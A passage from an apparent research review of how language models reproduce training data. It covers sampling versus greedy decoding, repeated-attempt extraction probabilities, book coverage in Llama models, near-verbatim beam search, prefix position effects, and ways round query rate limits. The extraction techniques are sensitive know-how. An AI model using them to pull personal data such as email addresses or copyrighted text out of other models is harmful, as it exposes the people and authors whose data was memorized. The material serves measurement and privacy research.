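The paper does not give this model's size, but it cannot be the XL model, because the three untruncated counts total 68, or 0.68% of the texts, while the XL model's rate in the search-limit test was at least 1.46%. The row most likely describes GPT-2 small, since the same table lists three fine-tuned models that are all built on it.

Counts this low can differ by luck, and the paper gives no significance test for them. A simple one is to treat each case as a coin toss. There were 112 verbatim cases under untruncated and top-k sampling together, and if the two methods copied equally often, each case would be equally likely to come from either. A split at least as uneven as 47 to 65 would then occur about 11% of the time. The other gaps work out as follows:

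| Kind of reuse | Untruncated against top-k | Untruncated against top-p |
|---|---|---|
| Verbatim | 11% | 4% |
| Paraphrase | 3% | 3% |
| Idea | less than 0.001% | 4% |

With six comparisons, a result at the 3% or 4% significance level is weak evidence on its own, and the difference in verbatim copying between top-k and untruncated sampling could easily be due to chance. Only the result for idea reuse under top-k sampling is very strong, and the detector performs worst on idea reuse.

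Combining the two kinds of reuse other than idea reuse makes the difference clearer, with 63 cases for untruncated sampling, 97 for top-k and 102 for top-p. If truncation had no effect, a gap from untruncated sampling as large as top-k's would arise about 1% of the time, and one as large as top-p's about 0.3% of the time. (This treats the cases as separate texts, although one text could contain both kinds of reuse.) The difference was also in the same direction at every model size. Truncation therefore probably increases reuse in GPT-2, but the counts are too small to show by how much, or whether top-k or top-p sampling copies more. A larger sample from OpenAI's collection could have reduced this uncertainty.

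Part of the gap may also come from differences in coherence. Untruncated sampling from GPT-2 tends to drift into nonsense, as Holtzman and colleagues had shown, while truncated sampling stays on topic. A detector that compares sentences by their distinctive words will find more matches in coherent text, whether or not the model memorized anything. This could inflate the paraphrase and idea counts for top-k and top-p sampling. It is a less plausible explanation for the verbatim counts, which require 256 identical characters in a row.

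Even exact copying does not always indicate memorization. The longest verbatim match, at 5,920 characters, was a list of bracketed numbers counting up from 1, which a model could continue without having seen that page. Other matches were standard website text, such as a newsletter sign-up notice that appeared in OpenWebText up to 9,978 times. The median verbatim passage was 483 characters long and occurred six times in the data, though some occurred no more than twice.

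Across the pre-trained models, the team counted 1,193 distinct reused passages: 388 verbatim copies, 507 paraphrases and 298 cases of idea reuse. Nearly 28% of these passages included location information and a person's full name. An automated search for more sensitive details, such as bank and social security numbers, found none.

### Why the large model copied more than the XL

Under untruncated sampling, larger GPT-2 models reused more training text. Under top-k and top-p sampling, GPT-2 Large reused more than GPT-2 XL, which has about twice as many parameters. This is surprising because Carlini and colleagues found that larger GPT-Neo models consistently completed more training passages.

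Lee and colleagues suggest that errors in detecting paraphrases and idea reuse may be responsible. Chance may also have contributed, since each condition can rest on few cases, as GPT-2 small's counts show. The two studies may also measure different abilities. Completing a passage from its opening tests whether the model has memorized it, while writing from an empty prompt also depends on whether the model happens to begin that passage. A larger model could have memorized more training text yet start it less often. The published results do not distinguish between these explanations.

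### A 50-token calculation

Lee and colleagues conjecture that models copy more with top-k and top-p sampling because these methods remove the less probable tokens, which may make the model more likely to choose a memorized one. They did not measure the token probabilities, but a calculation shows how strong this effect could be.

Suppose that the model has started a memorized passage with 50 tokens to go, and that at every step the true token ranks first with a probability of 0.95. Greedy decoding always takes the first-ranked token, so it always completes the passage. Untruncated sampling has to draw the right token 50 times in a row:

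$$0.95^{50}\approx 0.077$$

It therefore succeeds about 8% of the time. Under top-p sampling at $p=0.8$, the true token's probability reaches the threshold by itself, so the method discards every other token and behaves exactly like greedy decoding. The same is true for any $p$ up to 0.95, which covers most of the range in OpenAI's texts.

Top-k sampling helps less here. With $k=40$, it always keeps 39 alternatives to the true token, however unlikely they are. If the tokens it removes held 1% of the probability, the true token's probability would rise only from 0.95 to 0.95/0.99 ≈ 0.96. Over 50 tokens, that would raise the success rate from 8% to about 13%.

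The second case differs at one step, where the true token has a probability of 0.30 and ranks second to another token with 0.60. The table compares the two cases, again on the assumption that top-k sampling removes 1% of the probability at each step.

| Method | True token always first, at 0.95 | One true token second, at 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 100% | 0% |
| Top-p, $p=0.8$ | 100% | 33% |
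| Top-p, $p=0.98$ | at most 21% | at most 7% |
| Top-k, $k=40$ | 13% | 4% |
| Untruncated sampling | 8% | 2% |

In the second case, greedy decoding fails every time. Top-p sampling at 0.8 keeps both the rival and the true token at the difficult step, so it has a one in three chance of choosing correctly there, and it always chooses correctly at the other steps. But if the rival had a probability of 0.82 and the true token 0.15, top-p sampling at 0.8 would keep only the rival and would also fail every time. Untruncated sampling would still succeed about once in 80 attempts. A method that rarely succeeds can therefore extract passages that greedy decoding never will, which matters when someone can repeat the prompt.

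In a single attempt, greedy decoding is certain to produce any passage that untruncated sampling would produce more than half the time. A passage can't be more probable than its least likely token, so every token in such a passage must have a probability above 0.5. Each is therefore the top-ranked token, which is the one greedy decoding picks.

### Why the measured effect is smaller

In the first case in the table, top-p sampling at 0.8 succeeds 13 times as often as untruncated sampling. In the GPT-2 counts, top-p sampling produced only 1.5 times as many texts with verbatim copying as untruncated sampling did. The length thresholds make the smaller GPT-2 ratio more puzzling. The GPT-2 counts required a match of 256 characters, which is likely to be longer than the table's 50 tokens, and untruncated sampling has more chances to depart from the training text over a longer passage.

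One likely reason is that the model had strongly memorized much of the copied text. If each token of a sign-up notice has a probability of 0.999, untruncated sampling completes 50 tokens about 95% of the time, so truncation can add at most 5 percentage points. Most methods will fail to extract a passage that the model has barely memorized. Truncation makes the biggest difference for passages in between, such as those with a probability of 0.95 per token, and the GPT-2 texts may have contained few of them.

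The calculation also begins after the model has started the passage. GPT-2 had to reach that point without help, which truncation can make harder. Almost any word could follow an end-of-text marker, but top-k sampling allows only 40 tokens, so a passage that opens with any other token cannot appear at the start of the text.

In a smaller test on one of their fine-tuned models, Lee and colleagues found that reuse tended to rise with $p$, while changing $k$ made no significant difference. The calculation implies the opposite for $p$, since a lower $p$ removes more alternatives and should favour memorized text. The test used 1,000 texts per setting, so it isn't strong evidence, but it doesn't support this simple explanation.

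### Two findings with different baselines

Some papers report that sampling reduces memorized output compared with greedy decoding. Others report that top-k and top-p, which are also forms of sampling, increase it compared with untruncated sampling. Both can be true if top-k and top-p produce less memorized output than greedy decoding but more than untruncated sampling, as they do in the first case in the table.

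Top-k sampling ranges from greedy decoding at $k=1$ to untruncated sampling when $k$ equals the size of the whole vocabulary. Top-p sampling covers the same range as $p$ rises from near 0 to 1. Lee and colleagues cite McCoy for the finding that higher values of $t$, $k$ and $p$ make text more novel. Carlini and colleagues, who worked at the opposite end of the range, cited the same work as their reason for avoiding random sampling.

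The choice of baseline often depends on the definition of memorization. In their survey, Satvaty and colleagues note that one common definition, exact memorization, covers only greedy decoding, so it misses text that a model reproduces under other methods. Definition 3.1 in the prefix study has the same restriction. Researchers who use such a definition naturally compare other methods with greedy decoding. Lee and colleagues were studying ordinary writing, so they compared truncated sampling with the model's unmodified distribution.

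Diffusion language models start with a row of blanks and fill them in over several rounds, using the text on both sides, so they do not have to write from left to right. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling*, Wang and Asokan (2026) compared greedy decoding with other methods on one of these models, LLaDA-8B. They fine-tuned it on 10,000 messages from the Enron email collection and measured how many of the email addresses it could restore when shown part of each message. They tested four arrangements of the revealed text, such as the beginning only or both ends, and greedy decoding recovered the most addresses in three of them.

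The advantage was small, however, and the results were fairly stable at temperatures below 1. Wang and Asokan explain that the model gave most tokens such high probability that a little randomness seldom changed the output. Email addresses are also short. If each correct token has a probability of 0.95, untruncated sampling has a 60% chance of reproducing a ten-token address in full, compared with 8% for a 50-token passage. Two settings that ordinary models lack had larger effects. The model restored more addresses when it filled the blanks over more rounds and when it worked on a larger stretch of text at once.

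The effect of switching to top-p sampling at 0.9 depends on the method it replaces. A model should be less likely to complete a well-memorized passage from its opening after a switch from greedy decoding, but more likely to copy after a switch from untruncated sampling. Lee and colleagues argue that developers should judge decoding methods by the originality of their output as well as its quality and variety. Higher settings that make text more novel can also make it worse.

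## What changes when the same prompt is tried many times?

Greedy decoding gives the same output every time, so repeating a prompt extracts nothing new. Under random sampling, each attempt is a new draw, so a passage the model produces in one attempt out of six will probably appear within a few tries. With enough attempts, random sampling extracts more training text than greedy decoding, even though it usually extracts less in a single attempt. Hayes and colleagues showed how to calculate the number of attempts needed to extract any passage. Two later studies applied the calculation to whole books and extended it to copies with small errors.

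### A single token in second place

In their main example, Hayes and colleagues gave Pythia 12B the first 50 tokens of a training passage and compared its predictions with the next 50. The model ranked the true token first for each of the first 36 tokens. It ranked the 37th true token second, so greedy decoding chose a different token and diverged from the training text. If it had chosen the second-ranked token, it would have completed the passage, because the model ranked each of the remaining 13 true tokens first when given the correct preceding text.

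Top-k sampling with $k=40$ sometimes picks the second-ranked token, and it had a 16.2% chance of reproducing the whole suffix. The true suffix was more probable as a whole than the text greedy decoding produced. The standard test would still count this passage as not extractable.

Greedy decoding can fail on small details. Given the start of a Wikipedia article on a Japanese handball player, Pythia 12B with greedy decoding wrote that he competed in the 1984 Olympics, while the article has 1988. Top-k sampling had a 9% chance of reproducing the article's text exactly. For an article on a Polish village, greedy decoding placed the village south-west of a nearby town instead of east, and top-k sampling had a 10% chance of getting the passage right.

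### How many attempts a passage takes

Let $p_z$ be the probability that one attempt produces the true suffix of a passage $z$. Hayes and colleagues call the passage $(n,p)$-discoverably extractable if $n$ independent attempts with the same prefix produce the suffix at least once with probability at least $p$. (This $p$ is unrelated to the threshold in top-p sampling.) The standard greedy test is the special case in which $n$ and $p$ are both 1.

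One attempt fails with probability $1-p_z$, so $n$ independent attempts all fail with probability $(1-p_z)^n$. The chance of at least one success is 1 minus this, and the passage meets the definition when

$$1-(1-p_z)^n\ge p,\quad\text{or equivalently}\quad (1-p_z)^n\le 1-p.$$

Taking logarithms gives $n\log(1-p_z)\le\log(1-p)$. Since $\log(1-p_z)$ is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality:

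$$n\ge\frac{\log(1-p)}{\log(1-p_z)}$$

For the Pythia passage, $p_z$ is 0.162, so the suffix takes $1/0.162$, or about 6, attempts on average. A 95% chance of seeing it requires $\log 0.05/\log 0.838\approx 16.95$ attempts, which rounds up to 17. Less probable passages take far more:

| Chance per attempt ($p_z$) | Average attempts | Attempts for a 50% chance | Attempts for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
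| 50% | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| 16.2% | 6 | 4 | 17 |
| 4% | 25 | 17 | 74 |
| 1% | 100 | 69 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 693 | 2,995 |

If the sampling method discards even one of the true tokens, $p_z$ is zero and no number of attempts will help.

### Finding the probability without sampling

A researcher can compute $p_z$ without running the prompt thousands of times. The researcher gives the model the whole passage, including the true suffix, and records the probability the model assigns to each suffix token given the text before it. The researcher then adjusts these probabilities for the decoding method and multiplies them to get $p_z$. This procedure is called teacher forcing because the model predicts each token from the true text before it rather than from its own output.

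Hayes and colleagues processed the suffix one token at a time. In their study of books, Cooper and colleagues pointed out that a single pass through the model yields the probabilities for every position, which takes less time than generating one greedy completion. Hayes and colleagues also checked the method by sampling 1,000 continuations from Pythia 6.9B for each of 250 Wikipedia passages. The observed success rates matched the calculated ones.

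The same pass also works for other values of $k$, other temperatures, and other places to split the passage into prefix and suffix. Researchers can therefore vary prefix length and sampling method together with almost no extra computation. Neither the 2022 prefix study nor the 2023 sampling study varied both together. The calculation requires the model's token probabilities, so it suits developers and people studying openly released models.

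### Results on the Enron emails

Hayes and colleagues tested 10,000 passages from the Pile's Enron emails, using 50-token prefixes and suffixes. They compared greedy decoding with top-k sampling at $k=40$ and a temperature of 1. The last column below is the share of passages that top-k sampling could produce given unlimited attempts.

| Model | One greedy attempt | Top-k, unlimited attempts |
|---|---|---|
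| Pythia 1B | 0.76% | 5.27% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 1.30% | 9.04% |
| Pythia 12B | 3.07% | 16.07% |

Cooper and colleagues later reproduced the figures for the 1B model exactly. They noticed that the original prompts lacked the marker that normally opens a text. Adding it changed the two rates only slightly, to 0.74% and 5.52%.

The unlimited figures greatly overstate memorization because they include passages that might take billions of attempts to extract. Cooper and colleagues call this maximum a very loose upper bound because it also counts text that the model can produce through general prediction. The gap between the two columns widens with model size, from 4.5 percentage points to 13, which Hayes and colleagues take as evidence that greedy decoding underestimates larger models more. In relative terms, however, the gap narrows from about seven times the greedy rate to about five.

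With a realistic number of attempts, greedy decoding often does better. For Pythia 2.8B, top-k sampling needed more than 17 attempts per passage to match the greedy rate of 1.3% if a passage counted once it had a 50% chance of appearing. If the chance had to be 99.9%, it needed more than 169. Both numbers correspond to the same single-attempt probability:

$$1-0.5^{1/17}\approx 1-0.001^{1/169}\approx 0.04$$

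About 1.3% of the passages had at least a 4% chance of being extracted on each attempt. If a 10% chance of success is enough, three attempts would match the greedy rate. Larger models also needed fewer attempts to exceed their own greedy rates. When the required chance was 90%, Pythia 1B needed 150 attempts and Pythia 12B needed 40.

These matches were very unlikely to be lucky guesses. In the same test on 10,000 emails that were not in the training data, only 0.3% reached a 90% chance of appearing within 500,000 attempts, compared with 4.4% of the Enron passages.

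The choice of decoding method can change which model looks riskier. Pythia 1B completed more passages than GPT-Neo 1.3B under greedy decoding, but GPT-Neo had the higher rate under top-k sampling at every number of attempts. Among phone numbers that occur repeatedly in the Pile, those with more copies were extracted more often under both methods, and the advantage of repeated sampling grew with the number of copies.

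### Which sampling settings benefit most

Hayes and colleagues also varied the sampling settings for Pythia 2.8B. Under one threshold, a passage counted as extracted if it had at least a 10% chance of appearing. In one attempt, top-k sampling with $k=2$ extracted about 1.5% of passages, slightly more than greedy decoding, while $k=40$ and $k=80$ extracted less. With more attempts, the larger values of $k$ overtook both $k=2$ and greedy decoding. When the required chance was 90%, every value of $k$ above 1 extracted less than greedy decoding in one attempt. Top-p sampling and temperature followed a similar pattern, and the more random settings tended to gain most from extra attempts.

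Extra attempts help more when $k$ is larger, because fewer passages have a probability of zero. Even at $k=40$, about 9,000 of the 10,000 Enron passages had zero probability, so no number of attempts would produce them. Untruncated sampling probably recovers the least text in one attempt, but it gives every passage a nonzero probability. With this method, about 250 passages were almost certain to appear within 100 attempts, nearly twice the roughly 130 that greedy decoding completed.

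Trying the same prompt many times produced memorized text that greedy decoding missed in every model family tested, including Llama and OPT. The rates for those two families are probably too low because the prompts came from general web text that may not have been in the training data.

### Measuring whole books

An average over random passages can hide a book that a model has memorized almost completely. Cooper and colleagues therefore calculated $p_z$ throughout individual books, using the sliding window described earlier. After their first experiments in 2025, they extended the study to 200 books and 14 open-weight models. They picked half the books at random and chose the rest deliberately, including bestsellers and works by authors who were suing Meta.

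The table shows coverage for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and for *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, one of the plaintiffs. Coverage is the share of a book's text that lies in suffixes with at least the stated probability.

| Model | Book | At least 1% per attempt | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
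| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |

About 96% of *Harry Potter* lay in suffixes that Llama 3.1 70B would produce with a probability of at least 0.1%, the study's usual threshold. More than half of George Orwell's *1984* lay in suffixes with a probability of at least 25%, each of which would take four attempts or fewer on average.

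Such books are exceptions, since most of the 200 books had less than 2% coverage. When the team drew passages at random from Books3, only about 0.6% reached the 0.1% threshold in Llama 3.1 70B, which had the highest rate of the models tested. Size alone does not explain the differences between models. Coverage of Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist* was 49.1% for Llama 3.1 70B, but only 3.9% for DeepSeek V1 67B and 5.8% for Qwen 2.5 72B, which are similar in size.

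Coverage figures can't be compared directly with the Enron rates, because each character of a book lies inside many overlapping suffixes and counts as covered if any one of them is sufficiently probable. This method suits a search for memorized text, but it gives a higher number than testing each stretch of text once.

A longer prefix can make repeated sampling much more productive because it can raise $p_z$. For Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, coverage in Llama 3.1 70B rose from about 12.5% with 50-token prefixes to nearly 80% with 800-token prefixes. At a threshold of 0.1%, most of the book went from needing more than a thousand attempts per suffix, on average, to a thousand or fewer.

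These measurements find memorized text in pieces and would be an impractical way to copy a book. Someone would already need to have about half of the text to supply the prefixes, and might need a thousand attempts for each suffix. When the team regenerated *Harry Potter* from its opening words, they used beam search with eight candidates instead of repeated sampling, generating 50 tokens at a time. They intervened only to insert the next chapter heading when the model tried to stop at the end of a chapter. The result scored 0.992 on a similarity measure where 1 is a perfect match.

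### Copies with small errors

All the rates so far require an exact match, so a single misplaced space counts as a failure. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) relaxes this rule. In its main experiments, a 50-token output counts as near-verbatim if it can be turned into the true suffix by inserting, deleting or replacing at most five tokens in total.

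For one passage from *The Great Gatsby*, Llama 1 13B had a 14.3% chance of producing the exact suffix under top-k sampling. Greedy decoding produced a slightly different version, which had a 14.8% chance, also under top-k sampling, and another close variant had 6.7%. Adding up all the near-copies found gives a probability of at least 71.6%. A user would therefore get the passage almost word for word in about seven out of ten attempts, but the exact version in only one out of seven.

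Calculating this total directly is infeasible because, with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, more than a trillion texts differ from a 50-token suffix by two replacements or fewer. Random sampling is possible but slow. If the near-copies have a combined probability of 0.1%, it takes about 3,000 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, and about 100,000 to estimate the probability reliably.

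The team's alternative is a modified beam search, which they call decoding-constrained beam search. It works as follows:

1. At each step, the search extends each of 20 candidate continuations with only the 40 tokens that top-k sampling would allow, and keeps track of each candidate's exact probability.
2. It retains the 20 most probable candidates and repeats the process. After the last token it keeps all of them, up to 800.
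3. The researcher discards any candidate that is more than five edits from the true suffix and adds up the probabilities of the rest.

The search finds most of the probability because a memorized continuation can contain few unlikely tokens. For a 50-token continuation to have a probability of 0.1%, at most nine of its tokens can have a probability of 0.5 or less. The other 41 or more must be the model's first choice, so the continuation will usually stay among the leading candidates. The sum is a lower bound, since the search may drop some near-copies. The search takes about as much computation as 20 random samples. For one *Gatsby* passage in Llama 2 7B, it captured 89% of the probability the team had estimated from 10,000 samples.

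On 10,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data of OLMo 2 32B, both changes to the standard test increased the extraction rate:

| Method | Exact match | Up to five edits |
|---|---|---|
| One greedy attempt | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| Top-k, at least 0.1% per attempt | 1.42% | 2.57% |

Allowing five edits in the greedy output raised the extraction rate more than switching to top-k probabilities did. Many of greedy decoding's failures on these articles were therefore near misses, like the one about the handball player's Olympics. Rates for Wikipedia text written after the model's training stayed close to zero, so the increase did not come simply from counting predictable text as memorized.

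Cooper and colleagues found 4,324 passages of *The Great Gatsby* that could be extracted from Llama 2 70B. Of these, 1,606 met the 0.1% threshold only when the researchers allowed edits, and 1,289 had no chance of an exact match under top-k sampling. A typical difference was an extra space after a dash. The researchers suggest the model may have trained on several editions of the book.

Whether five edits is a reasonable tolerance depends on the text. A changed comma makes no practical difference to a copied page of a novel, but one wrong digit makes a phone number useless. Near-verbatim rates are therefore more useful for assessing copyright concerns than for assessing leaks of personal details.

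### Does greedy decoding reveal the most?

Greedy decoding was a sensible choice for Carlini and colleagues, who made one attempt per passage. But the greedy rate underestimates how much a model could reproduce, because it misses passages that would appear on a later attempt and passages that differ from the original by a few tokens. It can also overestimate what ordinary users will see, since most services sample at random and most people will not repeat a prompt dozens of times.

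The 2022 and 2026 studies used beam search differently, which is why their results may seem to conflict. In 2022, Carlini and colleagues found that beam search added less than 2 percentage points on average, but they checked whether one output per passage matched the suffix exactly. In 2026, Cooper and colleagues kept hundreds of candidates and added up the probabilities of every close match, which measures how much text repeated sampling could extract.

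### What rate limits can and cannot do

Hayes and colleagues suggest that a company could reduce extraction by limiting how many times a user can query its model. In their Enron tests, almost no passages had a high chance of appearing within ten attempts under top-k sampling. With a limit of ten queries, a passage with a $p_z$ of 0.1% would have only a 1% chance of appearing, and one with a $p_z$ of 1% would have about a 10% chance. But the Pythia passage with a $p_z$ of 16.2% would still have an 83% chance.

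Limiting the number of attempts gives little protection against someone who can choose the decoding method. If a service lets users set the temperature to zero, they can extract in one attempt any passage that greedy decoding reproduces. Cooper and colleagues also note that beam search can often produce a near-verbatim copy in one attempt even when the exact suffix has a $p_z$ of about 0.1%.

Limiting how many times each user can try a prompt does not limit the total number of tries across all users. In their book study, Cooper and colleagues imagine a million people independently entering the same prefix once. If the model has a 0.1% chance of producing the suffix each time, about 1,000 of them will see it.

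Repeated attempts also help more when the attacker can recognize the right answer. An attacker looking for a credit card number can check each candidate elsewhere, so one success in a hundred attempts may be enough. But someone trying to recover an unfamiliar page of a book has no such check and may not know which of a hundred versions is real.

An attacker with no particular passage in mind has little reason to repeat a prompt, because each prefix can yield at most one passage. Blocking repeated prompts would therefore mainly hinder people who want one specific text, and even they might get around the block by starting the prefix a few words earlier. Rate limits also don't apply to models that people can download and run themselves, which include every model in these three studies.

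## When does a short prefix work better than a long one?

A short prefix can outperform a long one when it comes from the very start of the text as the model saw it in training. Xu, Solergibert i Llaquet and colleagues (2025), in *Positional Fragility in LLMs*, found that 50 tokens from that point could make a model reproduce thousands more, while much longer prefixes that began slightly later extracted less. This is the strongest challenge so far to the rule that longer prefixes extract more text, but differences in where the prefixes began explain most of the apparent conflict with the 2022 prefix study.

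### An experiment with controlled positions

A model trains on text in pieces of a fixed maximum length, called training windows. A prefix's offset is the number of tokens between the start of the window and the start of the prefix. For example, a prefix at offset 100 skips the window's first 100 tokens.

Xu and colleagues trained their own models from scratch so they could control where each passage appeared and how often. They used Meta's Llama design at three sizes (1, 3 and 8 billion parameters) and 83 billion tokens of text. About 98% of the text came from educational web pages. For the other 2%, they used out-of-copyright books from Project Gutenberg as substitutes for copyrighted ones.

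The team put the test excerpts into groups of 500 and repeated each group a set number of times, from 1 to 128. Each book excerpt filled a whole window of 8,192 tokens, beginning with a start-of-document marker, so even an excerpt that the model saw 128 times was in the same position in the window every time.

They then prompted the models with prefixes of 50 to 5,000 tokens, at offsets from 0 to 2,048, and used greedy decoding throughout. They report most results as ROUGE-L scores, which measure how much of the true continuation appears in the output in the right order, with gaps allowed. A perfect copy scores 1, and two unrelated texts score about 0.18 because common words line up by chance.

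### Fifty tokens from the opening

The main comparison of prefix lengths used excerpts repeated 128 times and suffixes of 500 tokens. At offset 0, the 1B and 3B models scored highest with prefixes of about 50 tokens, and their scores fell as the prefix grew. The 8B model scored well at every prefix length.

The team also measured how far each model could continue from a 50-token prefix without an error. Each cell below gives the longest suffix that a model reproduced exactly, with the number of excerpts (out of 500) in brackets.

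| Times repeated | 1B model | 3B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | none | none | 50 tokens (2) |
| 16 | 50 tokens (1) | 500 tokens (4) | 5,000 tokens (2) |
| 32 | 3,000 tokens (1) | 7,000 tokens (1) | 8,000 tokens (46) |
| 64 | 5,000 tokens (1) | 7,000 tokens (3) | 8,000 tokens (131) |
| 128 | 7,000 tokens (1) | 8,000 tokens (3) | 8,000 tokens (248) |

After 128 repetitions, the 8B model reproduced almost half of the excerpts for 8,000 tokens, or roughly 6,000 words. A cap on prompt length would not stop this, because the prompt is only a sentence or two.

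Changing the prefix length also changes which text is tested. With a 50-token prefix, the score covers tokens 51 to 550 of the excerpt, while with a 5,000-token prefix it covers tokens 5,001 to 5,500. A lower score with the longer prefix therefore doesn't by itself show that extra context confuses the smaller models.

For a fixed target and starting point, a longer prefix cannot make an exact copy less likely under greedy decoding. Suppose that a 50-token prefix leads the model to write tokens 51 to 5,500 correctly. When it reaches token 5,001, its context is the same 5,000 tokens that a long prompt would have contained, so the long prompt must lead to the same ending. The falling scores therefore suggest that the smaller models recall text deep in the window less well, even with everything before it in the prompt. (ROUGE-L gives partial credit, so the argument is not watertight for that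 score.)

A short prefix has an advantage over a long one when the two start in different places. For a paragraph in the middle of a heavily repeated excerpt, supplying the excerpt's first 50 tokens and letting the model continue until it reaches the paragraph may work better than supplying the several hundred tokens just before it.

### What happens when the prefix skips the opening

Recall dropped sharply as soon as the prefix started further into the window. In one example, the 1B model received 500 tokens of an excerpt it had seen 128 times. When the prefix started at offset 0, the model reproduced the continuation almost perfectly. At offset 128 it got only the first few tokens right, and at offset 2,048 it wrote sentence after sentence about who had been the first to do something.

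Longer prefixes substantially improved recall at these later starting points in all three models, but even the longest ones never brought it up to its level at offset 0. Using a larger model did not solve the problem either, since the 3B model scored slightly higher than the 8B model at offsets of 64 and 128.

One possible explanation was that the marker at the start of each document triggered recitation. Xu and colleagues tested this by retraining the 1B model so that it could not attend to the marker. Recall at offset 0 hardly changed, so the opening words were enough without the marker. At an offset of 50, the retrained model scored up to 8% higher with prefixes of 750 to 1,500 tokens, which the team equates to about 40 more tokens recalled. Its scores still fell as the prefix moved further from the start of the document.

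The team attributes the drop to models relying heavily on the earliest tokens in the window to retrieve what follows. They connect this with earlier work on attention sinks, which found that the first few tokens of a prompt receive a disproportionate share of a model's attention. But skipping the start of the window both removes the opening words and moves the remaining text to the front of the prompt, where it never appeared during training. Either change could cause the drop.

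An earlier experiment with random strings gives some indirect evidence about which one matters. Speicher, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Memorisation in LLMs*, trained models to memorize strings of up to 1,024 random letters. When the string used a 26-letter alphabet, Pythia 1B could then predict nearly every letter from the short stretch just before that letter, less than a tenth of the string, even when the team replaced everything earlier with other random letters. Changing the number of replacement letters made no difference, but removing them all reduced accuracy drastically.

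This suggests that a passage's exact position matters less than having some text before it. Speicher and colleagues found that the older GPT-2 and OPT models, which encode each token's absolute position, relied much more on position to recall a string. However, random letters are a poor substitute for prose, and the earlier letters also show the model which alphabet to expect.

There is also some evidence of a start-of-window effect in OLMo 7B, which was not built to study it. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) reports that the model's memorization signal was strongest for text from the start of its 2,048-token window.

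### Do the two prefix studies conflict?

The test passages in Carlini and colleagues' 2022 paper could begin anywhere in a document, although Xu and colleagues write that this paper, like most earlier studies, took its prefixes from the beginning of documents. Carlini and colleagues picked entries at random from a suffix array, which is a sorted index of every position in the data that brings identical passages together. Several of their printed prompts start in the middle of a sentence or even a word, including one that opens with "ions:before", a fragment of a web page's style code.

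Few of these passages can have started exactly where a training window did, so the 2022 results correspond mostly to the later starting points in the new study. The two studies agree that longer prefixes extract more text in that condition. The new study also tested passages that start where a training window does, which the 2022 study hardly sampled.

The repeated text also differed between the studies. A software licence occurs at different points in many files, so a model trained on the Pile had no single opening to associate with it. In the newer study, every copy of an excerpt had the same opening and position. These uniform copies probably make the offset effect stronger than it would be for text that recurs naturally across the web, but they may better represent a book that developers process the same way each time.

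The scores are not comparable either. If a model writes the first 50 tokens of a passage correctly and then diverges, it passes the 2022 test, which checks exactly 50 tokens. On a 500-token suffix, the same output would score about 0.26 on ROUGE-L, if the other 450 tokens match at the chance rate of 0.18. Conversely, one wrong token near the start fails the 2022 test but barely lowers a ROUGE-L score if the model then returns to the original text.

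Xu and colleagues say their result "does not contradict previous work". The earlier book experiments with Llama 3.1 70B fit both findings. Longer prefixes generally extracted more text when the researchers sampled throughout a book, but the first few words of *Harry Potter* were enough to regenerate nearly all of it.

### Other text in front of the prefix

In ordinary use, a passage rarely appears alone in the prompt. Many services use retrieval-augmented generation, which searches a collection of documents and puts the results before the user's text. *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* (Satvaty et al.) tests whether this added text changes which memorized passages a model exposes.

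The exposure counts given earlier for Llama 3 8B, OLMo 2 7B and Falcon 7B come from this experiment. The team used chat-tuned versions of these models and scored each suffix three times: with the prefix alone, with the most closely related of 67,655 documents in front of the prefix, and with the least related one there instead. The documents came from Wikipedia, medical abstracts and a question-and-answer site.

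The total number of exposed passages changed little, but the totals hide some turnover. The paper gives the overlap between each pair of conditions, from which one can work out how many passages each model lost and gained. These are the results for Llama 3 8B with a related document:

| Prefix | Exposed without the document | Exposed with it | Exposed both times | Lost | Gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
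| 32 tokens | 116 | 95 | 88 | 28 | 7 |
| 64 tokens | 384 | 387 | 361 | 23 | 26 |
| 128 tokens | 659 | 672 | 635 | 24 | 37 |

The added document hid 24% of the passages that had been exposed without it when the prefix was 32 tokens long, but less than 4% when the prefix was 128 tokens long. The same share fell from 25% to 4% in OLMo and from 16% to 3% in Falcon. A long prefix therefore makes the result less sensitive to the text before the prefix. Satvaty and colleagues found that most of the passages that changed status were already close to the exposure threshold.

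However, adding text before the prefix could greatly change the model's chance of continuing an individual passage. Llama 3 8B had about a 6% chance of continuing a piece of Yellow Pages boilerplate from a 32-token prefix, but the chance fell to almost zero when a question about plotting statistical data came first. For the opening lines of Keats's "Ode on a Grecian Urn", the chance of a correct continuation rose from about one in 1.7 billion to one in 6,700 when the added text included a question about what to call a person who loves silence. An audit that tests prefixes only in isolation would miss cases like this.

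Adding a document pushes the prefix deeper into the prompt, yet it made little difference to the number of exposed passages when the prefix had 64 tokens or more. This is further evidence that moving a passage reduces extraction less than removing its opening does, at least for web text that may have appeared at many different positions during training. Xu and colleagues did not test the offset effect directly, because they did not put unrelated text before the opening words of their excerpts.

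### Text before and after a gap

Some models can use the text after the target as well as the prefix before it. In fill-in-the-middle training, the developer cuts a document into three parts and moves the middle one to the end, so that the model learns to write it after seeing both sides. This is useful for programming assistants, which often have to insert code into an existing file. Code Llama, StarCoder and DeepSeek-V3 were all trained this way.

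von Arx and Dieudonné (2026), in *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining*, trained two 3B models on the same data, one with this method and one in the ordinary left-to-right way. The data included Gutenberg excerpts of 4,096 tokens, repeated between 1 and 128 times. To compare the two sides of a gap, they gave the fill-in-the-middle model 100 tokens of context around a missing 32-token passage and varied how many came from each side.

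| All 100 tokens come from | Perplexity of the missing text | True tokens among the model's top 40 |
|---|---|---|
| after the gap | 60.23 | 77.60% |
| before the gap | 27.93 | 85.52% |

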